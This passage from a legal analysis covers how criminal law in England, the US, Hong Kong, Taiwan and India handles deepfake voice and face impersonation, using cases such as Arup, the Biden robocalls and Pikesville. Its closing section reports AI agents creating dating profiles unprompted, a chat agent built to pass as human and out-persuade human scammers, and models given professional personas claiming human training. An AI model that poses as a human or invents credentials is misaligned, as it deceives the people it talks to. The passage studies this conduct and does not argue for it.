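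Section 6 does not mention intention, but Parliament took its wording from the older offence of "going equipped" to steal or cheat, and the Home Office notes say that the case law on that offence should apply. In R v Ellames (1974), the Court of Appeal required proof that the defendant intended somebody, not necessarily himself, to use the article in a crime of the relevant kind. The prosecution need not identify a particular crime. Keeping a folder of cloned voices is therefore an offence if they are for a friend's phone scams, but not if a researcher keeps them to test detection software.

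Section 7 requires the supplier either to know that the article is designed or adapted for use in fraud, or to intend it to be used to commit or assist fraud. The words "designed or adapted" appear only in the paragraph on knowledge, and the opening words cover "any article", so the better reading is that a supplier who intends fraud is guilty whatever the article is. A summary in the Solicitors Journal, however, treats design or adaptation for fraud as part of the conduct element in every case. On that reading, someone who gives a gang an ordinary voice-cloning program of the kind audiobook publishers use, hoping that the gang will defraud people with it, might escape section 7 because the program was not designed or adapted for fraud.

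The supplier's knowledge is easiest to dispute when the supplier makes recordings to order. Suppose a freelancer produces a clip in which the streamer N3ON agrees to join a cryptocurrency project. A buyer might want the same clip for a parody, so the prosecution must show that the freelancer knew what this buyer wanted it for. A script containing payment details would help prove that, as would a request to make the recording sound like a private phone call. English courts also treat people as knowing something if they deliberately avoid asking because they expect the answer.

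Knowledge is much easier to prove against a service that caters to criminals. Tejay Fletcher ran iSpoof, a website whose customers paid to make calls that appeared to come from banks and to intercept one-time passcodes. He admitted offences that included making or supplying articles for use in fraud, and in 2023 a London court sentenced him to 13 years and four months. The case did not depend on AI-generated voices, but prosecutors could use the same charge against a voice-cloning service that catered to fraudsters.

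A company that sells voice cloning to the general public probably knows that some customers are fraudsters, but it has not designed its product for them and doesn't want them to commit fraud. Selling the product without basic safeguards may be careless, but neither part of section 7 covers carelessness, or even recklessness.

The company may commit an offence itself if it learns that a particular customer is running a scam and continues to serve that customer. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, it is an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that somebody will commit the crime and that the act will assist it, although acting reasonably is a defence. If a company commits an offence under the Fraud Act, section 12 also makes its directors guilty if they consented or connived. A newer offence of failing to prevent fraud applies to large organisations whose own staff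 or associates commit fraud.

Parliament has not always thought these general offences adequate. In 2015 it criminalised supplying specialist printing equipment knowing that the buyer will use it for crime, because police had struggled to prosecute people who sold it to makers of false documents.

American prosecutors have specific offences for equipment that makes false identity documents or payment cards. To convict the supplier of a voice-cloning tool, they would usually have to prove conspiracy or aiding and abetting, and the Supreme Court has long distinguished knowing about a customer's crime from taking part in it. In United States v. Falcone (1940), it cleared suppliers of sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers because the government had not shown that they knew of the distillers' conspiracy. In Direct Sales Co. v. United States (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler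 that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than a medical practice could use. Voice-cloning software is more like sugar than morphine because most of its uses are lawful, but a supplier may still be able to tell from a customer's unusual orders what the customer is doing.

In 2025 the US Supreme Court held unanimously, in Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos, that Mexico had not adequately alleged that gun manufacturers aided and abetted illegal sales. Mexico's main allegation was that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers although they knew that some dealers sold guns to traffickers. A voice-cloning company could make the same defence if it knew only that some unidentified customers were fraudsters. Canada's offence of passing on identity information would be easier to prove because it requires only recklessness.

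### The Hong Kong cases

Hong Kong police have publicised a series of deepfake frauds since 2023, and have mostly relied on conspiracy to defraud when arresting or charging people. This common-law offence also survives in England, where EMM Legal's guide for prosecutors, *Conspiracy to defraud*, describes it as a dishonest agreement between two or more people to defraud another. In Scott v Metropolitan Police Commissioner (1974), the House of Lords held that the conspirators need not deceive anyone. The defendants had bribed cinema employees to lend them films to copy. An agreement to get loans by using a deepfake to pass a face check therefore qualifies even if no person sees the deepfake.

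In England, the Attorney General's Office's *Use of the common law offence of conspiracy to defraud* (2007) sets out what prosecutors should consider before using this offence instead of the more modern statutory ones. Hong Kong prosecutors have a stronger reason to use it, because the statutory fraud offence there requires the deceit to induce a person to act.

The first Hong Kong case involved this kind of face check. Police accused a gang of applying for loans with stolen identity cards between September 2022 and July 2023. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using ‘deepfake’ face swap program* reports that the gang used the cards of at least eight people to open 54 bank accounts and make up to 90 loan applications, using face-swapping software when a lender asked for facial recognition. Only four applications succeeded, for a total of HK$200,000 (about US$26,000). The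 number of people arrested on suspicion of conspiracy to defraud later rose to nine, according to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024.

The best-known case cost the British engineering company Arup a thousand times as much. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam*, he suspected phishing until he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. He then authorised 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million. In Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), police describe the fraud as video calls from someone posing as senior officers of the company.

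The government's later answer shows that the deception was less interactive than this suggests. Police believed the fraudsters had made the meeting in advance from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice. The employee never had a conversation with the people on screen. The fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and arranged the payments by instant message.

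A forgery charge over Arup would depend on the video file and what it purported to be. A fraud charge could cover the email, the video and the messages as parts of one scheme, so the law presents little difficulty, but finding the fraudsters does. The money went to five local bank accounts, and police were still investigating in June 2024. The government named no suspects in its answer. Police were also still investigating a similar case from May 2024, in which a fraudster used a fake video conference to persuade a trading company employee to send nearly HK$4 million.

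Police have made many more arrests in romance scams, where the scammers worked from Hong Kong. In October 2024 they raided an industrial building in the Hung Hom district and arrested 27 people over losses of more than HK$360 million, according to RTHK's *Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance* (2024). CTV News' *Deepfake romance scam raked in US$46 million from men across Asia* reports that police held them on charges including conspiracy to defraud, and that the victims came from places including Taiwan, Singapore and India.

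The best-documented prosecution concerns a ring in Kowloon Bay. The Standard's *Deepfake dating crypto ring dismantled* reports that 31 people were arrested, including a professional footballer who allegedly chatted with victims online. The Standard's *Police charge nine more in 34m deepfake crypto scam* says that male and female recruits learned to pose as wealthy, attractive women. They sent victims AI-generated pictures and videos, made some deepfake video calls, and steered them to fake cryptocurrency platforms, where victims lost more than HK$34 million. The ring allegedly kept 40 to 50 percent of the money, and its overseas partners took the rest.

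All 14 defendants are charged with conspiracy to defraud, and four are also charged with money laundering. The Witness, a Hong Kong court-reporting outlet, reported that in early 2026 a magistrate released 11 of them on bail, kept three in custody and adjourned the case until 29 April so that prosecutors could prepare to transfer it to the District Court. That court can impose at most seven years in prison, half the maximum sentence for conspiracy to defraud.

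A case without deepfakes gives some idea of the possible sentences for deepfake fraud. 香港中通社's *6名馬來西亞人在香港電話詐騙被判囚40至53個月* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency report, covers six Malaysian men who ran equipment that placed more than 80,000 scam calls in ten days and took about HK$5.87 million from 43 victims. They pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud, and in July 2026 the District Court jailed them for 40 to 53 months, after the judge increased the sentences by a third because phone scams were so common. A judge could increase sentences for deepfake scams in the same way without a special offence.

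Taiwan has instead written the method into its Criminal Code, which sets a higher penalty for frauds committed with false images, sounds or electronic records of another person that the offender made by computer synthesis or similar technology. In December 2024, the New Taipei District Court convicted Huang Yuan-che of a fraud of this type that also involved posing as public officials, and sentenced Huang to one year and four months (*臺灣新北地方法院刑事判決*). To get the higher penalty, prosecutors must prove how the offender made the fake, which they need not do in an English fraud case.

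### When the lie is not for money or property

Some lawyers and governments conclude that existing law is largely sufficient for AI-assisted scams. Lim quotes an Australian government advisory body, the Productivity Commission, which argued in 2024 that existing regulation had adequately dealt with many of the same harms from earlier technologies. Existing law is sufficient for test case 1, because the caller intends to gain the mother's money by lying about who is speaking. That is fraud in England, cheating in India and, if the call crosses a state or national border, wire fraud in the United States.

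Test case 2 is usually fraud in England, but the prosecution has to prove more than the use of a fake passport. Section 5 limits gain and loss to "money or other property", and an empty bank account is not obviously either. In R v Gilbert (2012), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a woman who had lied to a bank to open an account, because the jury had not been properly told that she must have intended to gain by means of the lie. A customer who plans to run up an overdraft clearly meets that test.

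Someone who opens an account to receive the proceeds of other people's scams may argue that the gain comes from those scams, not from the passport. The prosecution could reply that the customer knowingly exposed the bank to a risk of loss, because British banks that receive such payments must now often share the cost of repaying victims. Someone who wants an account only to prove an address, or to get past an age check elsewhere, may intend no gain or loss. Possessing a false identity document is then the better charge, if a court accepts the image as a document.

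American law has a similar limit. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that a state licence is not the state's property before the state issues it, and in 2023 that depriving someone of useful information is not property fraud. Under these rulings, using deception to open an account that the customer never means to put money through might not be property fraud.

Jones and Watkinson identify the definition of gain as the point where English prosecutors can run into difficulty. Loss is defined just as narrowly, although it includes failing to get money that one might otherwise have received. Somebody who sends an employer a fake recording to stop a colleague getting a promotion and pay rise can therefore commit fraud, but somebody who posts the same recording to humiliate the colleague does not. A fraud charge is no help in test case 3 because nobody there is seeking money or property.

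### What a fraud charge leaves out

Even when fraud clearly applies, the person whose face or voice the offender copied may not count as a victim. In law, the Arup fraud was committed against the company that lost the money, and the chief financial officer whose image the fraudsters copied lost no property. In the Sanchez case, the identity-theft count concerned the misuse of N3ON's identity, while a wire fraud count alone would have concerned the organisers who paid. England has no identity-theft offence to add, so a fraud conviction there may contain no finding that the defendant wronged the person imitated. English judges also set the starting point for a fraud sentence mainly by the amount lost or intended to be lost, which does not measure that wrong.

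Official records can have the same gap. Between November 2023 and May 2024, Hong Kong police counted 21 online deepfake clips that impersonated officials or celebrities, and the platforms removed them at the police's request. The government said police had received no reports of anyone being defrauded as a direct result. A count based on money lost would therefore include no victims, although each clip attributed false words to a real person.

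In July 2026 a Hong Kong legislator asked for figures on blackmail involving AI-generated material and for a law to protect people from unauthorised imitation. The government replied in *LCQ11* that AI was a tool and "not an independent category of crime", so police kept no separate count of such cases. It did not commit to the law, but said that the Law Reform Commission's cybercrime subcommittee was studying offences that might include deepfakes.

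A person imitated in a fraud can still sue. Jones and Watkinson list defamation, data protection, intellectual property, privacy and harassment as possible grounds under English law. But the person has to find the offender and usually pay for the case, whereas in a fraud prosecution the state does both.

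## Impersonation without a money motive

In test case 3, the smear or political fake, the deceiver isn't after money or property, so a prosecutor has to find an offence that protects what the deception did harm, such as an election or a school. American prosecutors tried this with two recordings that circulated in January 2024. One case ended in an acquittal and the other in a four-month sentence.

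### The Biden robocalls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and told them to save their vote for November. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025). The calls also displayed a false number, which made them appear to come from the treasurer of a committee urging Democrats to write Biden's name on the ballot (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, 2024).

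The state charged Kramer under two statutes that do not mention AI. One makes it a felony to suppress votes by "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" on "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information". The other makes it a misdemeanour to make a phone call in which the caller "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". Neither requires a money motive or proof that anyone was deterred from voting. Prosecutors brought 13 counts under each statute, one for each of 13 voters who had received the call. Eleven counts under each statute went to trial in June 2025. Each felony carried a maximum sentence of seven years, and each misdemeanour one year.

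Kramer admitted arranging the calls, so the dispute was over his intent and whether the offences covered his conduct. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, not a real election protected by the voter suppression law, because the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar at Biden's request. They also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the primary, which he won on write-in votes.

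The straw-poll argument is legally weak, because New Hampshire held the primary under its own statutes, whatever the party thought. Before the trial, however, the judge ruled that the party's actions were relevant to Kramer's intentions, so the jury heard about them. She also agreed to tell jurors that the court accepted as fact that the state had held its presidential primary that day, but they were free to reject this.

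The argument about Biden's candidacy is stronger. He was running for president nationally, and the statute does not specify which election a candidate must have entered. But a court that reads criminal statutes narrowly could conclude that a "candidate for office" in an election law means someone standing in that election. The missing name matters less. The US Supreme Court had accepted personation by voice over the telephone in *Lamar*, and listeners could tell from Biden's voice and catchphrase who was supposed to be speaking.

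Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI and called the project "my one good deed this year". A good motive is no defence to knowingly trying to deter voters, but jurors who believed him might have doubted that he was trying to deter anybody. The message's request that people not vote that Tuesday was strong evidence against him.

The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Ramer writes that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but juries do not give reasons. These jurors may have decided that Biden was not a candidate, or that Kramer did not mean to deter voters. They may also have thought the prosecution unfair. Judges in New Hampshire tell jurors that they "should" convict if the state proves its case, not that they must. Different jurors may also have had different reasons.

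The verdict therefore does not establish that the statutes exclude cloned voices. It binds no other court, and no appeal court will rule in this case on what "candidate" means, because the constitution forbids retrying someone after an acquittal. If the definition was the problem, the legislature could expand it to include write-in candidates without mentioning AI.

### A regulator's fine and an earlier election case

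The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, had fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* reports. The fine was for the disguised number, since federal law prohibits sending misleading caller identification with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Under that law, it does not matter whether Biden was a candidate or the primary was official.

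The fine is a civil penalty, so the FCC did not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and Kramer's acquittal did not cancel the fine. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay. The FCC cannot collect the money itself, so the Justice Department would have to sue him for it. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The fine penalises only part of the deception, because this rule would not have covered the same recording sent from an honestly displayed number.

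Federal prosecutors had already used an 1870 law against a similar trick that involved no AI. Before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey posted images, styled as Hillary Clinton's advertisements, telling her supporters they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to injure people in the exercise of their constitutional rights. In July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he joined an agreement with anyone. Someone who acts alone in commissioning a cloned voice, or whose helper does not know its purpose, would have the same defence.

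### The recording of a school principal

The other recording purported to be of Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, Maryland. A voice like his insulted Black students and Jewish people. The recording reached staff by email and spread on social media. Eiswert received threats, police watched his house, and he did not return to the school. His union said at once that the recording was a fake, but many people did not believe the union.

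In April 2024 police arrested Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. They alleged that he had made the recording to retaliate against Eiswert for looking into a payment of about $1,900 in school money to Darien's roommate. Forensic analysts found signs that the recording was AI-generated and then edited by a person, and detectives linked Darien to the email account used to send it.

Prosecutors charged Darien with theft, stalking, retaliating against a witness and disrupting school activities. The theft charge concerned the payment, not the recording. Each of the other charges covered only part of what he had allegedly done to Eiswert. Retaliation depended on treating the principal as a witness because of the payroll inquiry, and stalking required a course of conduct. Disrupting school activities fitted easily because the recording had caused turmoil at the school, but it is an offence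 against the running of the school and carries a maximum of six months in prison.

Maryland also had an identity-fraud statute, but it punished people who assumed another's identity with fraudulent intent to obtain something of value or avoid a debt, or to escape prosecution. Darien had allegedly wanted to harm Eiswert, so the prosecution had to rely on other offences. Even California's general impersonation offence might not have applied, because the supposed leaker did not claim to be the speaker, as was also true of the fake Sadiq Khan recording.

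In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disrupting school activities, maintaining his innocence but accepting that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him. The court sentenced him to four months in jail, and prosecutors dropped the other charges. When police announced the arrest, Scott Shellenberger, the county's chief prosecutor, had pointed out that disrupting school activities carried only six months and suggested that the legislature might need to update the law.

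The case is weaker evidence of a gap than it may seem, because prosecutors dropped more serious charges in a plea agreement, so no court decided whether those charges covered the conduct. Still, the only charge that led to a conviction over the recording was available because Eiswert worked in a school. Prosecutors could not have used it if a colleague had done the same to a warehouse manager.

### The dispute in Britain

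Politicians in Britain disagree about whether impersonation needs its own offence. In 2022, the House of Lords committee that examined the Fraud Act recommended that the government consult on making identity theft a specific crime. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would create an offence of digital identity theft. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* reproduces the House of Lords exchange of 4 March 2026.

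Lord Katz, speaking for the government, accepted that digital identity theft was not a separate offence but said the behaviour was "already captured by existing legislation". He cited the Fraud Act for using another person's identity to gain or to cause loss, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 for unauthorised access to personal data, including biometric information.

Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative, supported the amendment, arguing that at least five Acts covered parts of the problem but were written for a different age. Lord Holmes, also a Conservative, had earlier called the existing law "clearly out of date and full of gaps", in a speech he published as *Amendment 359*. Baroness Coffey did not think a new offence would necessarily reduce fraud, but she wanted prosecutors to be able to use it. Clement-Jones complained of "mixed messages", because the minister had called the law adequate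 while promising that a review would look at it carefully. He withdrew the amendment without a vote, and the Bill has since become the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

The Fraud Act 2006 works well against voice-cloning scams, so Davies's point about the age of the statutes does not show that they fail. Clement-Jones and Davies also relied on a figure of about 60% for the share of fraud that involves stolen identities. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) gives about the same proportion for the first half of 2026, but as a share of the cases that members reported to Cifas' own database, not of all fraud. The Fraud Act already plainly covers much identity fraud.

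Katz's answer is still incomplete. He notes that the Fraud Act requires an intention to gain or cause loss, which is missing in test case 3. The Computer Misuse Act punishes people who access programs or data knowing they have no permission, so it covers a thief who breaks into a phone to copy voice messages, but not someone who clones Khan's voice from his public speeches.

On 8 June 2026 an MP who had worked in counter-fraud told the Commons about a serving member of the armed forces whose house purchase was delayed because stolen details had led to a warning on his credit file. Westminster Brief's *Identity fraud* records that Dan Jarvis, the security minister, named the Data Protection Act 2018 alongside the other two statutes. That Act makes it an offence to obtain or disclose personal data without the data controller's consent, but the only penalty is a fine. It is also doubtful whether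 copying a voice from a video that its owner has posted publicly counts as obtaining data without consent.

The soldier's case differs from test case 3 because whoever used his details was probably defrauding a lender. The lender was the victim in law, although the soldier also suffered. Jarvis said the government was arranging for police to refer people like the soldier to services that help them repair their records. This may help them more than a prosecution would, but it does not make the misuse of their identity an offence.

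### Jonathan Fisher's proposed offence

The review Katz mentioned was by Jonathan Fisher KC, a barrister specialising in financial crime. The government had asked him to examine whether fraud offences were keeping pace with modern crime. The UK government's *Independent review of disclosure and fraud offences part two terms of reference* listed identity theft and the use of AI among the matters to assess. The review's report, *Fraud in the Digital Age*, appeared on 14 July 2026.

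Fisher concluded that the Fraud Act was broadly fit for purpose. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The Fisher Fraud report* (2026), he found it flexible enough to cover the vast majority of new kinds of fraud, because most trials still depend on whether the defendant was dishonest and meant to gain or cause a loss. He described fraud using AI as "a significant evolution in the threat landscape" (quoted by the legal commentator Rozenberg, 2026), but did not think the definition of fraud had to change.

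Fisher nevertheless recommended a new offence of identity-based impersonation. Rozenberg explains that people whose identities are stolen do not count as victims of fraud unless they lose money. In Fisher's view, an identity thief takes "something deeply personal, the essence of who a person is". The council in Wokingham, a town west of London, still tells residents in *Identity* (2025) that using their details is not in itself a recordable offence, although using them to commit a crime is.

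This is consistent with his support for the Fraud Act. The Act protects property, and the new offence would protect a person's control over their own identity. Under the new offence, N3ON or the chief financial officer imitated in the Arup case could be a victim in law, as well as whoever lost the money. Fisher's reasoning also applies to Khan, whose control over his own voice did not depend on whether the faker wanted money. Whether the offence would protect Khan depends on its drafting. If Parliament required a connection with fraud, the offence would still exclude test case 3. If Parliament defined impersonation as claiming to be somebody, as California does, the offence would exclude fake recordings presented as leaks.

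Fisher proposed that the offence be summary-only, so magistrates would try it without a jury and could impose only a short sentence. He wanted the maximum for serious fraud to rise from 10 to 20 years, so he clearly regarded impersonation alone as much less serious. A summary offence is quick and cheap to prosecute, but prosecutors must normally start the case within six months of the crime. Police took three months to arrest Darien, whose workplace gave them a short list of suspects, and an anonymous account abroad could easily take longer to trace. Parliament can extend the limit, as it has for grossly offensive messages sent over public networks. The general law on attempts also does not cover summary offences, so someone whose fake never reached an audience might escape prosecution.

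The government has neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences* (2026) records that Jarvis promised in March 2026 to publish the report with a response. The report appeared in July, but the response published with it dealt with Fisher's earlier report on the disclosure of evidence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Review urges UK government to reform disclosure and fraud offences*. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson said that the 47 fraud recommendations affected several departments and that the government would respond "in due course".

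### Harassment, false messages and defamation

Existing English offences that protect people from distress cover some versions of test case 3. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires a course of conduct, which for a single victim means conduct on at least two occasions. Its stalking offence, added in 2012, lists publishing material "purporting to originate from a person" as an example of behaviour associated with stalking. A former partner who repeatedly posts cloned voice notes in a woman's name could therefore be guilty, whether or not he wants money. Someone who posts a single, very distressing clip probably could not be, even if a million people share it, because the sharing is other people's conduct.

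Sending a single clip is enough to commit the offence of false communications under section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023. The prosecution must prove that the sender knew the information was false, intended it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to somebody likely to encounter it, and had no reasonable excuse. In August 2024 a court jailed Dimitrie Stoica for three months for a livestream in which he falsely claimed that far-right rioters were chasing him.

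The person imitated may also be likely to encounter the message. If Darien had sent his alleged recording to an English school, Eiswert would have been bound to hear it, and a jury could easily have concluded that the sender meant to hurt him. The offence concerns false information, not who the sender claims to be, so it would not matter that the voice was presented as a secret recording. The maximum sentence is similar to that for disrupting a Maryland school, but the offence would also cover a recording that imitated a warehouse manager.

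The fake Khan recording is a less certain case. In November 2023 the Metropolitan Police decided that it was not a criminal offence. Section 179, which came into force at the end of January 2024, might have changed that assessment. Prosecutors would have to prove that the maker intended to cause psychological or physical harm, and proving that they foresaw disorder would not be enough. Somebody who wanted to embarrass a politician or stir up an argument could plausibly deny that intent.

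Section 179 would rarely cover a call like Kramer's, because missing a primary does not usually cause psychological or physical harm. English election law fits better. Since the Elections Act 2022, the offence of undue influence has included acts designed to deceive people about the administration of an election, if the purpose is to stop them voting. A message suggesting that people who vote now will lose their vote in November is deception of that kind. A message in a party leader's voice that only said this election did not matter would probably not be covered, because it would give no false information about how to vote.

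Defamation law protects reputation, so it is the closest substitute for a victim like Eiswert or Khan. Attributing invented words to a real person can be defamatory if the words would make others think badly of that person. English claimants must show serious harm to their reputation and normally have to sue within a year. In the United States, public figures must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. This is hard to prove against a newspaper that made a mistake but easy to prove against the person who generated the recording, if the claimant can identify them.

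England abolished criminal libel in 2010, but some places still prosecute defamation. In New Hampshire, it is a misdemeanour to purposely communicate information that you know is false and know will tend to expose a living person to hatred, contempt or ridicule. A federal appeals court upheld that law in 2022. The offence would have fitted the Pikesville recording well, but not Kramer's message, since telling people to save their votes does not bring Biden into contempt.

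India punishes defamation with up to two years in prison, and the Supreme Court upheld the offence in 2016. Together with the forgery provisions on reputation, this gives Indian prosecutors more offences to charge over a smear than English prosecutors have. In practice they may still treat the impersonation as incidental. *Impersonation*, by the Indian research organisation IT for Change, describes a man who created a Facebook account in a woman's name and used it to post altered images of her. The court accepted that the false account was meant to intimidate her, but punished the images as obscene material. IT for Change objects that such a conviction does not address the loss of reputation that the impersonation caused.

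A person who has been impersonated can also use data protection law. The law firm Kingsley Napley advises that someone whose photograph or identity a catfisher has used can complain to the Information Commissioner, who may investigate and impose penalties. The victim can also sue for compensation, including for non-financial harm.

### The free-speech objection

Legislatures could avoid many of these difficulties by making it a crime to circulate a convincing fake of a real person, whatever the motive. In the United States, such a law would have to be consistent with the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *United States v. Alvarez*. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine and Medal of Honor recipient. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, even if the speaker gained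 nothing and nobody relied on the claim.

The Court struck down the Act by six votes to three, but no single set of reasons had a majority. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, denied that speech loses constitutional protection simply because it is false. He reasoned that if the government could punish lies about medals without showing harm, it could also draw up a list of other subjects about which lying was a crime. He also thought that public ridicule had already dealt with Alvarez, since "the remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true".

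Justices Breyer and Kagan cast the other two votes on a narrower ground. They accepted that the government could sometimes punish lies but thought the Act covered too many harmless ones, such as a boast in a bar. In their view, laws that survive generally require specific harm or cover only lies that are especially likely to cause it. Justice Alito, dissenting, replied that lies of this kind have no value in themselves and that true speech could not remedy them when there was no complete public list of medal holders.

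Both opinions against the Act distinguish it from impersonation offences. Kennedy's example was impersonating a government officer, which he said harms the integrity of government as well as the truth. Breyer observed that impersonation statutes usually concern acts and may require proof that someone was deceived into doing something. A federal appeals court relied on such distinctions in 2014 when it upheld section 912, which makes it an offence to pretend to be a federal official.

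Alvarez lied about himself, whereas a cloned voice makes somebody else appear to speak. The harm to that person is closer to defamation, which the First Amendment has never fully protected. Answering the lie with the truth, the usual remedy, also works less well. Eiswert's union denied from the start that the recording was real, but he was still out of his job when police announced the arrest three months later. For these reasons, American courts would probably accept an offence that requires knowledge that the recording is fake and an intention to do serious harm with it.

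An offence without those limits is more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Read literally, New Hampshire's law on impersonating candidates would apply to a comedian who telephones a friend as Donald Trump, even if the friend recognises the joke. The state can defend its voter suppression law more easily, because the Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that it did not doubt states could prohibit messages intended to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures. But that remark concerns only the rules of voting, and appeal courts have struck down broader state laws against lying in political campaigns, partly because those laws let officials or a candidate's opponents use the criminal process against critics.

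India has already tried a broad offence. Section 66A of the Information Technology Act, added by the 2008 amendments, punished people who sent emails or electronic messages to mislead recipients about the messages' origin, with up to three years in prison. The sender did not have to intend any further harm, and the offence would have covered many cloned voice notes. Other parts of the section punished messages that were grossly offensive, or knowingly false and sent to cause annoyance. After police used it against people for posts about politicians, the Supreme Court struck down the whole section in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), holding that it was too vague and covered protected speech as well as harmful speech.

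## How AI agents come to pass themselves off as people

In the cases so far, prosecutors could name a person who they said had chosen to fake a voice, a face or a document. In the hypothetical test case 4, nobody made that choice, because an agent opened an account posing as a stranger without being told to. The evidence that agents actually do this comes from a few incidents in 2026 and a larger number of experiments, and much of it involves more human input than first appears.

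### The MoltMatch profiles

An Austrian researcher created the agent program OpenClaw in November 2025. Users download it, connect it to a language model and send it instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram. The agent can then send emails and buy things on their behalf. Some users sent their agents to Moltbook, a site where agents post messages to one another. Others used MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners.

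In February 2026 the news agency AFP examined MoltMatch's most popular profiles. Its article, published in The Star as *Hot bots*, describes Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California. To explore what his OpenClaw agent could do, Luo told it to join Moltbook and other platforms. Without further direction, the agent made him a dating profile and began screening possible partners. Luo said he was looking for love, but that the profile did not show who he really was.

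Luo operated the agent, and his instruction was broad enough to cover a dating site. Anyone who matched with the profile would have wrongly believed that Luo wrote it, though he was the person they might have met.

Another profile is closer to test case 4. "June Wu" had nine matches and ranked third among the site's most wanted, but the photographs showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong told AFP that she had no AI agent, did not use dating apps and had not consented. If an agent found her photographs and built the profile unprompted, no human chose to impersonate her. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought it more likely that a person had linked an agent to a fake X account that used Chong's photographs. He pointed out that the site allowed agents only to swipe, match, message and tip. If he is right, a human impersonator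 took the photographs and the agent only interacted with other users.

The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, instead attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw itself. Chun's explanation deserves more weight because it relies on how the site worked, but it is still an inference, and it is hard to reconcile with the profile that Luo's agent made. Records from Nectar AI, which ran this version of MoltMatch, and X would be the best evidence of who opened the account, but neither company responded to AFP.

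### Four levels of human input

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, asked AFP whether an agent misbehaves because of poor design or because its user told it to. Most documented cases fall somewhere between the two. An operator may tell an agent to deceive, tell it to win by any means, or give it a neutral goal that it could achieve honestly. The deception may also be completely unforeseen. These differences matter because most serious offences depend on what a person intended or knew.

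These levels overlap. "Neutral" describes what the operator said and "unforeseen" describes what the operator expected, so a neutral instruction can lead to an unforeseen deception. The most useful distinction is whether the task made the deception an obvious risk. Someone who asks an agent to handle their letters might expect it to sign one in their name, but few people would expect an agent to invent several people to argue on its behalf.

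### Told to deceive

Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, reported that the Movchan Agency had pitched stories to journalists through invented publicists, some with AI-generated faces. In such an operation, people make the decision to deceive, even if software produces the faces or the emails.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, describes how researchers built a chat agent to pass as human. Language models by default reply instantly, write long and faultless messages, and never start a conversation, and developers train them to disclose that they are AI. The researchers had to overcome these habits, and instructed the agent to send informal messages of 10 to 30 words and reveal details about itself gradually.

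The same researchers compared the agent with human partners who had similar personas and the same instructions. Gaetano reports in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (2026) that the bots persuaded people to install an app 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the humans. The comparison is imperfect because the bots recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, each with a different pretext. The researchers told the agent to act as a person and designed it to get round the training that discourages this.

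An operator can also instruct an agent to pose as a person without realising it, by giving it a professional role. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave sixteen downloadable models roles such as a neurosurgeon with 25 years' experience, then asked four questions about their expertise, including how they had acquired their knowledge. With no role, or when told that they were AI assistants, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. With a professional role, the average fell to 36.2%, ranging from 60.1% for a financial advisor to 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. Some models claimed to have attended medical school and trained in surgery.

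Nobody in Diep's experiment asked "Are you an AI?", so a low score does not mean that a model denied being one. But the prompts gave the models a human biography, and many of them elaborated on it. In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon role, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A bank that names its sales agent Priya and gives her a career history may therefore get a machine that talks as if it were human, and a specific instruction to be honest about its nature would make that much less likely.

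### Told to win at any cost

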